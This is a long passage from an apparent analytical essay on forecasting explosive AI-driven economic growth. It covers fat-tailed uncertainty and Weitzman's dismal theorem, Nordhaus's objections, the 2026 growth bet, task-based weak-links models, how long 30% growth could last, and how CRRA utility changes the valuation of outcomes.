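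With so few doublings left, it hardly matters whether they speed up. If each doubling took 10% less time than the last, the wait would be 18 months instead of 21. The effect is larger for time horizons, where going from 15 minutes to 10 years takes 16 doublings and the same speedup cuts the wait from 73 months to 37. The AI Futures Project has also moved its dates earlier again. The title of its November 2026 update gives 2027 as the year of the "intelligence explosion" after all.

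### Uncertainty about the growth rate

A forecast can have an infinite mean even if none of its growth curves ever reaches infinity. Suppose the economy grows at a constant but unknown rate, and the forecaster's probabilities for that rate follow a normal distribution with a mean of 2% and a standard deviation of 3%. After 100 years, the natural logarithm of output relative to today's has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 3. Median output is e^2, or 7.4 times today's, while mean output is e^(2 + 3²/2), or 665 times today's.

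With mean growth rate μ, standard deviation σ and a horizon of T years, the formula is

mean output = e^(μ·T + σ²·T²/2)

Since T is squared in the second term, the gap between the mean and the median grows very quickly. After 200 years the median is 55 and the mean is 3.6 billion.

Both means are finite. Half of the mean of 665 comes from growth rates above 11%, which have a probability of about 1 in 740. Ignoring the fastest 1% of growth rates lowers the mean to 168, ignoring the fastest 0.1% lowers it to 357, and ignoring only the fastest one in a million lowers it to 639. These figures approach 665 as the excluded share shrinks, so the tail dominance is weak.

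This calculation treats the standard deviation of 3% as known. In practice the forecaster has to estimate it from a limited record, and the true figure might be larger. Mean output after 100 years would be about 22,000 times today's with a standard deviation of 4%, and about 4 × 10^22 times today's with 10%. A forecaster who is unsure of the standard deviation has a mixture of infinitely many models, one for each possible value. The models with the largest standard deviations dominate the mean, just as the fastest-growing model did before.

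With a standard prior (the forecaster's probabilities before seeing the data), averaging the bell curves over all the standard deviations the data allow gives a Student-t distribution. It looks much like a bell curve in the middle but has fat tails. The probability of a very high growth rate shrinks like a power of that rate, while output after 100 years rises exponentially with it. An exponential eventually outgrows any power, so mean output is infinite.

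More data make the tails thinner, but never thin enough to make the mean finite. With 100 observations, the distribution would be roughly a Student-t with 100 degrees of freedom. If the centre stays at 2% and the scale at 3%, probability multiplied by output peaks at a growth rate of about 12% and then falls, as it would for a bell curve, but at about 93% a year it starts to rise again and never stops. The chance of a growth rate above 93% is less than 1 in 10^50, so no simulation would ever draw one, and no record of past growth could show whether the tail has the right shape. The mean is infinite entirely because of these outcomes, in which the economy grows by more than 93% every year for a century.

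### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Economists first studied this problem for falling consumption. They usually measure how good an outcome is with a utility function of the CRRA type (short for constant relative risk aversion):

U(c) = c^(1−γ)/(1 − γ), or ln c if γ = 1

Here c is consumption, and a larger gamma means extra consumption loses value faster as people get richer. If gamma is 2, utility is −1/c, which never rises above zero but falls without limit as consumption approaches zero.

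Geweke (2001), in *A note on some limitations of CRRA utility*, showed that whether expected utility is finite can depend on fine details of the probability distribution and of what people knew beforehand. In one example, the logarithm of consumption is normally distributed. Expected utility is then finite for every gamma if people know the mean and variance, but infinite for every gamma except 1 if they have to learn both from data, starting from a standard prior.

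Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, turned Geweke's example into a general argument. Set consumption today at 1, call consumption about two centuries from now C, and let Y = ln C be the total growth in between, which is negative if consumption falls. Weitzman asked how much consumption people would give up today for one extra unit that they were certain to receive in the future. The amount is

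E[M] = β·E[C^(−γ)] = β·E[e^(−γ·Y)]

where E means expected value and β reflects how much people care about the future. C^(−γ) is marginal utility, the value of a little extra consumption, and it is very high when people are very poor.

If Y follows a bell curve with a known mean μ and a known standard deviation s, the answer is finite:

E[M] = β·e^(−γ·μ + γ²·s²/2)

Now suppose that people do not know s. Weitzman gave it a prior probability proportional to s^(−k), where a larger k means less initial belief in large values, and updated this using n observations of growth. The tails of the resulting distribution for Y follow a power law whose exponent depends on n + k. As Y falls, marginal utility rises exponentially, which is faster than the tail probability shrinks, so E[M] is infinite for any finite n. Weitzman showed that the original distribution need not be a bell curve, because uncertainty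 about s produces a fat tail by itself.

To get a finite answer, Weitzman put a floor, D, under consumption, comparable to the level at which a person starves. The floor depends on λ, the rate at which people trade consumption against a risk of death, measured in multiples of their consumption. For gamma above 1,

D = [1 + (γ − 1)·λ]^(−1/(γ − 1))

Studies of the risks that individuals accept suggest a λ of around 100. If γ is 2, D is then about 0.01, a 99% fall in consumption, and the highest possible marginal utility, D^(−γ), is about 10,000. Weitzman thought that λ should be much higher for the death of civilisation. With a λ of 1,000 and the same γ, D is about 0.001 and the highest possible marginal utility is about 1 million.

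By the dismal theorem, E[M] grows without limit as λ does, for any given n and k. This is true for any fixed amount of data, although if λ is fixed, enough data will bring E[M] to its true value. The result of a cost-benefit analysis can therefore depend mostly on λ, which nobody knows how to measure for a civilisation.

Explosive growth creates the same problem in the opposite direction. The Student-t has two fat tails, and gamma determines which one matters. Written in terms of Y, utility is e^((1−γ)·Y)/(1 − γ). If gamma is below 1, the upper tail makes expected utility infinite. This includes expected output, which is the case where gamma is 0. If gamma is above 1, the utility gained from extreme wealth is limited but the utility lost to extreme poverty is not, so the lower tail makes expected utility infinitely negative. If gamma is 1, utility is Y, which has a finite mean. Choosing a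 gamma of 2 to stop explosive growth from dominating the answer may therefore make economic collapse dominate it instead.

### Nordhaus's objections and Weitzman's reply

Nordhaus accepted the theorem but thought its assumptions were too strong. With gamma above 1, CRRA utility falls to minus infinity as consumption approaches zero. A society with such a utility function would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid that might end all consumption, even if the chance of a collision were 10^(−1,000,000). Real societies accept tiny risks of disaster when removing them would cost too much. Nordhaus suggested treating zero consumption as extremely but not infinitely bad.

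A fat tail alone doesn't make the result infinite, either. In the dismal theorem, the logarithm of consumption has a power-law tail, which makes near-total collapse far more probable than a power law in consumption itself would. Nordhaus worked through the milder case, a power law in consumption with tail exponent k (unrelated to Weitzman's k), where a smaller k means a fatter tail. Expected marginal utility is then finite as long as gamma is below k + 1. Similarly, for explosive growth, if the chance that output exceeds x falls like x^(−k), expected output is finite when k is greater than 1.

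Nordhaus then estimated k from economic history, using output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Output fell by 15% or more in about 11% of ten-year periods. The largest fall was in Liberia, where war cut output per person by 89% between 1984 and 1994. The estimated tail exponent, k, was 4.2 for all these disasters and 2.4 for falls of more than 70%. Using k = 3, Nordhaus concluded that gamma would have to be at least 4 for an infinite result, which is higher than economists normally observe.

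This evidence is useful for national disasters but weak for global ones. The lower exponent comes from a handful of countries, and with k at 2.4, a gamma of 3.4 would be enough to make the expected value infinite. Those countries could also trade with and receive aid from a world economy that still worked. Explosive growth has no comparable record, since no country has grown at 30% a year for decades.

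Another objection was that scientists know more than they can learn from a sample of past observations. Weitzman had assumed a 1% chance that doubling the greenhouse gases in the atmosphere would eventually warm the world by more than 20°C. Nordhaus used 400,000 years of Antarctic ice-core data to argue for an upper limit of about 12°C, which would rule out strong tail dominance. Nordhaus also criticised Weitzman for averaging the 95% quantiles of 22 climate studies, as if they had all used the same data. If the studies are partly independent, they should be pooled, which gives a thinner tail than the average suggests. The same issue arises in combining growth forecasts. A mixture is appropriate when only one of several rival models can be true, but separate measurements of a single quantity should narrow the forecast.

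Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, replied that infinity was "a side show", since anyone can remove it by limiting utility or cutting off the distribution. The result is a large finite number that depends on where the limit is, and Weitzman thought this lack of robustness was the real problem. To illustrate it, Weitzman compared a fat-tailed and a thin-tailed distribution for the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide. Both give a 50% chance of more than 3°C and a 15% chance of more than 4.5°C. But the chance of more than 10°C is 1.4% under the fat-tailed distribution and 0.00007% under the thin-tailed one, a ratio of 20,000 to 1. Observations of ordinary warming would hardly help to choose between them.

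Weitzman also pointed out that a policymaker who thinks each of the two distributions is 50% likely to be right should lean towards the policy that suits the fat-tailed one, because losses are so much larger if the tail is fat. This is the mixture problem again, with the fat-tailed distribution in place of the explosive model.

Nordhaus and Weitzman disagreed less than their exchange suggests. Nordhaus showed that the evidence on climate change does not require an infinite expected value, but he agreed that analysts should check for strong tail dominance. Weitzman's reply does not depend on the expected value being infinite. His point matters more for growth forecasts, because a forecaster can always make the mean finite but may not be able to defend the resulting number.

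### Putting a limit on output

A forecaster who gets an infinite mean has learned that the answer depends on whatever stops the growth, and that the model leaves this out. The obvious repair is to cap output at some multiple, K, of today's. Take the example with a 25-year horizon, and replace the 30% model with a hyperbolic model that blows up within the 25 years and has a weight of 1%. The other models have an average output of 1.87, so

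mean output = 0.99 × 1.87 + 0.01 × K

A cap of 1,000 gives a mean of about 12, a cap of 1 million gives about 10,000, and a cap of 1 billion gives about 10 million. If the forecaster has no reason to prefer one cap to another, the mean is as arbitrary as the cap. Ignoring probabilities below a cutoff has the same defect. In the year-50 forecast, each tenfold reduction in the cutoff multiplied the mean by ten. The only solution Weitzman accepted was strong independent knowledge of how extreme the outcome could be. For explosive growth, that means evidence about physical and economic limits.

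The forecaster may not need to know the cap precisely. With an infinite mean, measures A and B from the earlier example cannot be compared with their costs, because A's gain is infinite. With a cap, A's gain is 1% of mean output, and B's is 2% of what the ordinary models contribute to that mean. A is better than B if the cap is above about 185 times today's output, and A is worth a cost of 5% of today's annual output if the cap is above about 315 times today's output. A forecaster who can show that output could rise a thousandfold within 25 years if the hyperbolic model is right can therefore make both decisions without knowing whether the cap is a thousand or a billion times today's output.

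## Checking the explosive model: how likely it is and how long it could last

Judging whether world output could rise a thousandfold in 25 years requires estimating both the chance that explosive growth starts, which sets the model's weight, and how many years it would last. Most published arguments are about the chance, but the duration can matter more.

### Why past growth barely sets the weight

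Bayes' rule gives the standard way to update a model weight. The forecaster takes the odds on the model before seeing the data (the prior odds) and multiplies them by the Bayes factor, which is the probability of the data under that model divided by their probability under its rivals. With a prior weight of 3% and a Bayes factor of 1.2,

new odds = (3 : 97) × 1.2 = 3.6 : 97, or a weight of about 3.6%

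Ten years of growth data can provide a factor of roughly 1.2. For example, the exponential and hyperbolic curves in the first table both start at 3% growth a year. If the hyperbolic curve is true and random shocks typically move each year's growth by 1.5 percentage points, ten years of data will typically multiply the curve's odds by 1.2, 20 years by about 8 and 30 years by about 16,000. The data eventually settle the question, but by year 30 growth has already reached 5.5% a year.

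Most explosive models of AI are harder to test than this, because they predict ordinary growth until AI can do most human work. Until then, growth data give a Bayes factor close to 1, so the forecaster's initial weight on the model barely changes. Stan (2026), in *IMF says AI investment is keeping global growth near 3%*, reported in October that the head of the International Monetary Fund credited AI spending with keeping world growth near 3%. That rate rules out an explosion that has already begun, but a forecaster who expects one in the 2030s would also have predicted growth of about 3% now.

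Decades of data may not be enough to distinguish exponential growth from growth with a blow-up date. Hüsler and Sornette (2011), in *Evidence for super-exponentially accelerating atmospheric carbon dioxide growth*, fitted both curves to world population over several periods. The exponential did worse on the data from 1850 to 1965, but on the data from 1970 to 2008 they could not tell the two apart. They chose the exponential for the later period because it is simpler. That choice is sensible for describing the past, but a forecaster who drops the other curve for the same reason gives it zero weight, which the data do not justify.

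Growth rates give an earlier warning than levels that an explosive model is failing. World population stayed close to von Foerster's 1960 curve until about 1993, but its growth rate peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved, according to Open Philanthropy. Anyone watching the rate could have begun to doubt the curve about 25 years sooner.

Measures of AI capability have the same problem as measures of output. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis of METR's time horizons, found that four curves fitted the data up to December 2025 about equally well. The curves differ on when AI will reach a 125-year horizon, meaning a 50% chance of completing a task that would take a person 125 years. The reanalysis gives a 95% range of June 2031 to October 2033 if the horizon grows exponentially, and July 2028 to March 2032 under one of the accelerating curves.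 Under the curve that levels off, AI almost never reaches that horizon. *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's data and concluded that the fastest progress had already happened.

A better method is to test each curve on data held back from the fit. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* did this for four measures of capability and found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three. Two straight lines, the second steeper than the first, described those three best. This is evidence that progress became faster, but not that it keeps accelerating towards a blow-up date.

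Because the data provide so little evidence, the estimate depends mostly on the prior, and reasonable priors differ widely. Economic growth has accelerated sharply at least twice in the past 10,000 years, in the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Counting two accelerations by years gives a prior of 0.5% per 25 years. But world output has doubled only about 16 times over that period, so counting by doublings gives a prior of about 13% for the same 25 years, which is roughly how long output takes to double at 3% growth.

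Debate has not closed such gaps. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes a 2022 tournament in which 80 AI experts and 89 superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting contests) estimated the chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100. The organisers rewarded participants for explaining their reasoning and for predicting the other group's answers. The median expert estimate began and ended at 25%, while the median superforecaster estimate fell from 5% to 2.5%. In a follow-up, 22 people with opposing views spent 20 to 80 hours each learning to summarise the other side's case in a way that side accepted, but their forecasts did not converge. The article concludes that the arguments are weak evidence, so people are right not to change their estimates much.

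### What a published probability refers to

Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation and subsequent explosive growth, both by the end of the century, at "about even". This estimate already includes the chance that AI never becomes capable enough. They describe Davidson as giving a 30% chance of explosive growth this century if sufficiently advanced AI arrives. A forecaster who thought such AI was 60% likely would multiply 30% by 60% and get an overall chance of 18%. The two published figures are further apart than they look because only Davidson's assumes that the AI arrives.

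They reach even odds because standard growth models generally predict an explosion once AI can replace human labour, and because they find that many of the objections don't make clear how much growth an obstacle would still allow. They take regulation and production bottlenecks more seriously. They also warn against high confidence in their own figure, since it comes from applying models well outside the conditions they have been tested in.

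A probability that explosive growth starts by 2100 has to be converted to a 25-year probability before it can be used to weight the explosive model in a 25-year forecast. Suppose the chance of a start is the same every year, with even odds of a start by 2100. The chance of a start within 25 years is then 21%. If growth is 2% a year before the start and 30% afterwards, expected output after 25 years is about 31 times today's. Half of that average comes from cases where explosive growth starts in the first three years, which have a combined probability of under 3% but the longest time to compound. Ruling out a start in the first eight years would reduce expected output from 31 times today's to under 6 times. Evidence about the next decade therefore matters far more to a 25-year average than the probability of a start by 2100.

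### The 2026 growth bet

In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill, with Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen, bet the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho that the United States would see fast growth. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if real output per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15% above its highest level at any time up to a year before that quarter. Comparing output with its earlier peak means that a rebound from a recession does not count. MacAskill's side staked $60,000 and Moll's side staked $240,000.

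At these 4:1 odds, a bettor who cares only about the money should take the fast side if they think the probability of explosive growth is above 20%, and the slow side if they think it is below. Both sides accepted, so the bet implies that the fast side's estimate is above 20% and the slow side's is below. It does not show how far either estimate is from 20%, which need not be anyone's estimate. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* calls the bet a genuine disagreement and sides with Moll.

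Even the 20% dividing line assumes that a dollar is worth as much to the winner in either outcome. The stakes rise with consumer prices, but that does not correct for everyone being richer. Let v be the value of a dollar in the fast-growth world, as a fraction of its value in the ordinary one. The bet breaks even for both sides at a probability of

p = 1/(1 + 4v)

If v is one half, the dividing line moves to 33%, and if v is one quarter, it moves to 50%. MacAskill's side would need to be more confident of the jump for the bet to be worthwhile, while Moll's side could accept the bet at a higher probability of the jump, because it would lose only when money mattered less. The effect could also be small, because the bet pays out as soon as official figures show the jump. If a dollar loses value in proportion to income, a 15% rise in income moves the line only to 22%.

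The value of a dollar is harder to judge for MacAskill's share, because any winnings go to a charity working on AI safety or threats to humanity's survival. During an explosion, extra money might be unusually useful to such a charity, or it might arrive too late to help. Reputation also matters, since the parties agreed the terms publicly on X and put no money in escrow.

The event they bet on also differs from the explosive model in earlier examples, because MacAskill could win without the world economy ever growing at 30%. One year of 15% growth instead of 2% raises output 25 years later by only 13% if growth then returns to normal.

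### What interest rates imply

Bond markets involve far more money than this bet. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that investors who expected explosive growth would push up real (after-inflation) interest rates. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer, so borrowers would have to offer more to attract their money. A high risk of extinction would also raise rates, because people who expect to die soon have little reason to save. Using inflation-linked bonds and surveys of inflation forecasts from 89 countries, Chow and his colleagues found that long-term real rates are higher when expected growth is higher. Share prices are harder to interpret, since faster growth raises future profits but higher interest rates reduce what those profits are worth today.

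This evidence can test a large weight but not a small one. Suppose that a dollar loses value in proportion to how rich people are. In the 30% model, a dollar paid in 25 years is then worth only 1/706 as much as a dollar today, so investors price a 25-year bond almost entirely on the other models. Giving the explosive model a weight of w cuts the bond's value by a share of about w, which raises the yearly real rate over T years by roughly

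−ln(1 − w)/T

For a weight of 25%, that is 1.15 percentage points. It falls to 0.12 points for a weight of 3% and about 0.01 for 0.3%, both too small to distinguish from normal bond market movements. Faster growth within the explosive model would make almost no difference, because a dollar is already nearly worthless in that model.

Low real rates would therefore be evidence that investors do not think an explosion is 25% likely, if they have thought about it and trade on their views. But low rates would not help a forecaster choose between 3% and 0.3%, and at either probability the explosive model accounts for more than half of the mean.

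### Five assumptions behind an explosion soon

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, call growth above 10% a year "extremely unlikely" in advanced economies over the next 10 to 15 years, and suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline. They make no claim about 2080 or 2100, so they could accept Erdil and Besiroglu's even odds and still be right. They also accept that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, and that a textbook growth model can turn it into an explosion in output. Their objection is that such a model depends on five assumptions, which all have to hold:

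- Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things that AI automates.
- Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much of the gain.
- AI automates research, so that technology improves explosively.

If each of the five assumptions had an independent 50% chance of holding, the chance that all five held would be only 3%. At 80% each, it would be 33%. But the assumptions are not independent, because AI that could quickly automate the whole economy could probably automate research as well. If either all five held or none did, a 50% chance for each would mean a 50% chance for all five.

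Some of the assumptions may also be unnecessary. Erdil and Besiroglu's second model reaches 30% growth with fixed technology, so someone who finds it convincing can drop the fifth assumption.

On the speed of automation, Erdil and Besiroglu reply that growth in their model falls only slightly if investment takes a few years to produce new AI workers. They also doubt that regulation could hold automation back for long, because that would require lasting cooperation between countries that each have a strong incentive to defect. Their reply addresses delays in building AI workers better than delays in using them. A hospital or building firm may need years to reorganise around a technology it could buy today, which is the kind of lag Moll and Imas have in mind.

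Erdil and Besiroglu point out that AI could make investment more profitable and shift income towards people who save more of it. An economy can also grow quickly by producing machines rather than consumer goods, as long as someone finances them. They concede that households expecting to be rich might save less, which Chow and colleagues expect to raise interest rates.

Cyberattacks would have to be frequent to stop explosive growth, because an economy growing by 30% a year would recover from losing a fifth of its output in less than a year. A single disaster would matter more if it led governments to restrict AI for a long time.

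Another argument is historical. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, Besiroglu argues that accelerations on this scale are fairly normal, since farming societies probably grew much faster than hunter-gatherers, and industrial ones faster still. Poor countries catching up with rich ones have also often grown at double-digit rates. But those countries could copy existing technology, and the earlier accelerations took far longer than a decade. This history is therefore a better reason to take the possibility of an explosion this century seriously than to expect one by 2033.

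### Weak links

The second assumption has the most detailed work behind it. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, model the economy as a set of tasks that depend on one another, so that the scarcest task limits the whole. (This is the economist Charles Jones, not Benjamin Jones.) However cheap the software for designing a house becomes, someone still has to wire it. The model measures this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is low when plenty of one task does little to make up for a shortage of another. For any σ below 1, making some tasks infinitely productive raises output only by a factor of

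(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

where s is the share of total costs that went on those tasks. Jones and Tonetti use a σ of 0.3. If AI did a third of the economy's work with infinite productivity, output would rise by less than 20%. The table applies their formula to larger shares and other values of σ.

| Share of costs automated | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.2 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
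| 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |
| 99% | 7.2 | 100 | 1,000,000 |

A forecaster needs these caps on output when a model predicts explosive growth. The caps range from trivial to enormous, and when σ is 1, output has no cap.

The formula also leaves the remaining tasks unchanged. If the displaced workers and machines moved into those tasks and were just as productive there, output could rise by up to a further factor of 1/(1 − s). The first gain in the table would be as much as 78% instead of 19%. For 95% automation with a σ of 0.3, the cap would be about 72 times today's output instead of 3.6 times. Some jobs, such as an electrician's, take years to learn, so the true figure would probably be between the two estimates for a while.

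Jones and Tonetti then simulate the future, letting automation speed up the research that produces more automation. In one version, machines keep improving at the same pace as they have across American business in the past few decades. Growth speeds up, but reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. In the other, machines in every industry improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

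The first version also shows why we will not soon be able to tell from economic data whether the explosive model is right. Jones and Tonetti ran one case in which 3% of tasks are never automated, one in which every task is eventually automated, and one in between. Growth ends up low in the first case and explosive in the second, but the paths are indistinguishable for 75 years.

The strongest reply to the weak-links argument is that it depends on people staying essential. Erdil and Besiroglu say that critics who expect people to prefer human-made goods and services may not be taking seriously the idea of AI that can flexibly replace human labour. If AI and robots can do every task, the last weak link disappears, and even Jones and Tonetti's own model produces explosive growth. The two sides disagree less about the equations than about whether and when the last few percent of tasks will be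 automated.

Economists who use the same formula can also reach different results because they choose different inputs. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares two 2024 papers that did so. Daron Acemoglu's inputs imply that AI adds less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade, while Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel's imply about 0.7. At the other extreme, AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* describes scenarios by the economist Anton Korinek in which growth reaches 18% a year. A forecaster who assigns a weight to each model should therefore also vary the inputs within it.

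### Automated AI research

Those who expect an explosion have the most recent evidence for the fifth assumption, since AI already does part of the work of improving AI. Ord describes a simple model, from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, of how this could lead to explosive growth. In the model, AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. The faster computers double the researchers' own speed, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, until computing speed becomes infinite after four years.

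Ord's main finding is that this result depends on the time it takes to go round the loop once, which he calls the generation time. Someone has to design each new chip, build it and put it to work before it can help to design the next. Reaching infinity at a finite date requires infinitely many trips round the loop before then, so the generation time has to shrink towards zero fast enough to fit them all in. If the generation time has a minimum above zero, growth can still be faster than exponential but can't reach infinity in finite time.

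Suppose the loop in Solomonoff's model can never take less than six months. The first three doublings still take two years, one year and six months, but the fourth takes six months instead of three. After four years, computers are 16 times as fast instead of infinitely fast, and their speed then quadruples every year.

A minimum generation time removes the infinite expected value, but the remaining growth is still very fast and may last for many years. Ord adds that such models usually track the efficiency of AI rather than its intelligence, which could also improve. These points are a good reply to anyone who doubts that AI research can speed up. They don't answer Moll and Imas, who accept the speed-up but doubt that it will quickly increase production of food, housing and care. A forecaster therefore needs separate estimates for the speed-up in research and its effect on production.

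### How long 30% growth could last

The three-model example assumed that 30% growth would continue for 25 years. If growth instead falls back to 2% after 10 years, output after 25 years is 18.6 times today's level rather than 706 times, and the explosive model accounts for 23% of the mean rather than 92%. In the table, the model's weight stays at 3% and only the duration changes.

| Years of 30% growth | Output after 25 years | Share of the mean | Break-even weight |
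|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.5 | 8% | 25% |
| 10 | 18.6 | 23% | 9.2% |
| 15 | 62 | 51% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 210 | 78% | 0.9% |
| 25 | 706 | 92% | 0.26% |

Each extra year of 30% growth instead of 2% raises output by 27%, so nine and a half extra years increase the model's contribution to the expected value as much as multiplying its probability by ten. Forecasters who debate whether that probability is 1% or 10% should spend at least as long on whether the growth would last 10 years or 20.

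Duration also determines whether the earlier disagreements matter. If the growth lasts 25 years, the 2.5% from the tournament's superforecasters and the 25% from its AI experts are both far above the break-even weight, so an analyst who used either as the model's weight would get a mean that comes mostly from the explosive model. If it lasts 10 years, only the AI experts' figure would give that result, because the superforecasters' figure is below the break-even weight.

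The length of explosive growth can also change which safety measure is best. With 25 years of explosive growth, measure A is worth 0.230 and measure B, which works only under the ordinary models, is worth 0.036. With 10 years, A is worth 0.024, which is less than B's unchanged 0.036 and too little to justify a cost of 0.05. The ranking switches at about 15 years.

A late start has the same effect as an early end. If growth stays at 2% for 15 years and then jumps to 30% for 10, output after 25 years is again 18.6 times today's. But with a late start, the rapid growth may continue after that, so an analyst with a longer horizon would value the two cases very differently.

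Physical limits are too distant to constrain explosive growth much over 25 years. The sunlight reaching the Earth carries roughly 9,000 times as much energy as people now use. If energy use rose in proportion to output, growth of 30% a year would take 35 years to reach that limit, and a more efficient economy could go further. Growth would reach economic limits sooner: tasks that still need people, factories that take years to build, and governments that decide to slow growth. Jones and Tonetti's formula is one way to estimate the first of these limits. If that limit caps output at 72 times today's level, 30% annual growth can last just over 16 years.

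Forecasters rarely know how long explosive growth would last, and averaging over the possible durations gives a higher expected output than using the average duration. If 30% growth is equally likely to last 5, 10 or 15 years, average output under the model is 29, compared with 18.6 if it lasts exactly 10 years. The 15-year case supplies almost three quarters of that average. One case can therefore dominate the expected value even within a single model, so forecasters should look hardest at the evidence for the longest duration.

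As a check, Moll and Imas suggest thinking about levels before growth rates. They note that growth of 16.6% a year would make people ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30. Someone who gives a 3% chance to "30% growth" should ask whether they also give a 3% chance to a world economy 706 times as large by the early 2050s. If the second probability is lower, the difference is the chance that the growth starts but does not last.

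### Estimates that are high by mistake

Even when estimates are careful, choosing the option with the highest one tends to select an option whose errors make it look better than it is. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. Suppose an analyst compares ten safety measures that each lower the chance of catastrophe by exactly one percentage point, and the estimates have a typical error of one point either way. On average, the best-looking measure will appear to lower it by about 2.5 points. If expected output is 23 times today's, the analyst would value that measure at 0.58 times today's output when it is really worth 0.23. The explosive model makes this overvaluation about twelve times larger, because without that model expected output would be only 1.87 times today's.

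In a 2011 post for the charity evaluator GiveWell, Holden Karnofsky argued that people should correct such estimates by shrinking them towards a prior. If the prior and the error both follow bell curves, the corrected figure is

prior mean + k·(estimate − prior mean), with k = s²/(s² + e²)

where s is the standard deviation of the prior and e that of the error. Suppose the analyst knows from experience that measures of this kind lower the risk by about one point, with a standard deviation of half a point. Then k is 0.2, and an estimate of 2.5 points shrinks to 1.3.

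Karnofsky went further, concluding that beyond a certain point a larger estimate should lower the analyst's expectation, because extreme estimates are often the least reliable. Suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and an estimate's standard error always equals the estimate. An estimate of 1 then gives an expected value of 0.5, but an estimate of 100 gives only 0.01.

That conclusion depends on the shape of the prior. Suppose estimates of an option's value are typically wrong by a factor of about 2.7 in either direction. If the logarithm of the true value has a bell-curve prior with the same spread around a median of 1, the correction turns an estimate of 100 into 10 and an estimate of 1 million into 1,000. If the prior instead has a fat tail, in which a value ten times as large is a tenth as likely, the correction divides both estimates by 2.7, so the estimate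 of 1 million falls only to about 370,000.

A bell curve can be far too confident as a prior for growth. For average growth over 25 years, a bell curve with a mean of 2.5% and a standard deviation of 1% puts the chance of 30% growth below 1 in 10^160, which no realistic evidence could overcome. A forecaster in 1700 who applied the same method to the slow growth of earlier centuries would have ruled out the Industrial Revolution.

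Shrinking is also a mistake if the forecaster has already done it. A weight of 3% that comes from a prior and a Bayes factor already includes the scepticism built into the prior, and so does the mean of 23. Shrinking that mean towards 1.87 would count the same scepticism twice. But if the forecaster took the 30% growth rate from the most dramatic of ten published models, and chose the 3% weight from a feeling that it should not be zero, neither number has been corrected. The forecaster should then set priors for the growth rate, its duration and the weight before computing the mean again.

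## Valuing the outcomes: income, diminishing utility and bounded utility

After estimating how likely explosive growth is and how long it would last, a forecaster still has to decide how much good the extra output would do. In the calculations so far, the value of a safety measure is the output it protects, so an extra dollar counts the same however rich people are. If an extra dollar counts for less when people are richer, the explosive model's share of the expected gain in the three-model example can fall from 96% to 6.5% with no change in the forecast.

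### CRRA utility and its ceiling

Under CRRA utility, the function used in the dismal theorem, each doubling of consumption divides the value of an extra dollar by 2^γ. A doubling therefore halves that value if gamma is 1, divides it by four if gamma is 2 and leaves it unchanged if gamma is 0. With a constant, ū, added to the earlier formula, the utility function is

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1 − γ), or ū + ln c if γ = 1

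Here c is consumption per person as a multiple of today's, and death has a utility of zero. The constant ū sets how much better it is to be alive than dead.

If gamma is 1 or less, utility rises without limit as people get richer. If gamma is above 1, the second term is negative and shrinks towards zero, so utility approaches ū but never exceeds it. With a gamma of 2, for example, the first doubling of consumption adds 1/2 to utility, the second adds 1/4 and the third 1/8, and the total gain never exceeds 1 however many doublings follow.

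In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Charles Jones (2023) sets ū from the value of life. Standard estimates value the life of a 40-year-old American with 40 years left at about $10 million, or $250,000 a year. Consumption per person is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. Utility today is therefore 6, and ū is 6 with log utility (a gamma of 1) and 7 with a gamma of 2. With a gamma of 2, even infinite wealth would raise utility only to 7, 17% more than today.

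The table applies this to the three-model example, assuming consumption per person rises in line with output. It shows gains over today's level, measured in years of today's consumption.

| Utility | Gain, 2% model | Gain, 4% model | Gain, 30% model | 30% model's share of expected gain | Break-even weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (γ = 0) | 0.64 | 1.67 | 705 | 96% | 0.12% |
| Log (γ = 1) | 0.50 | 0.98 | 6.56 | 25% | 8.4% |
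| γ = 2 | 0.39 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 6.5% | 31% |

With a gamma of 2, the explosive model would need a weight of 31% to supply half the expected gain. Replacing it with a hyperbolic model in which output becomes infinite within the 25 years would raise the gain in the explosive case only from 0.999 to 1. A forecaster with this utility function therefore does not need to know whether output would stop at a thousand or a billion times today's level. With log utility, the hyperbolic model would still make the expected gain infinite, because infinite output has infinite utility.

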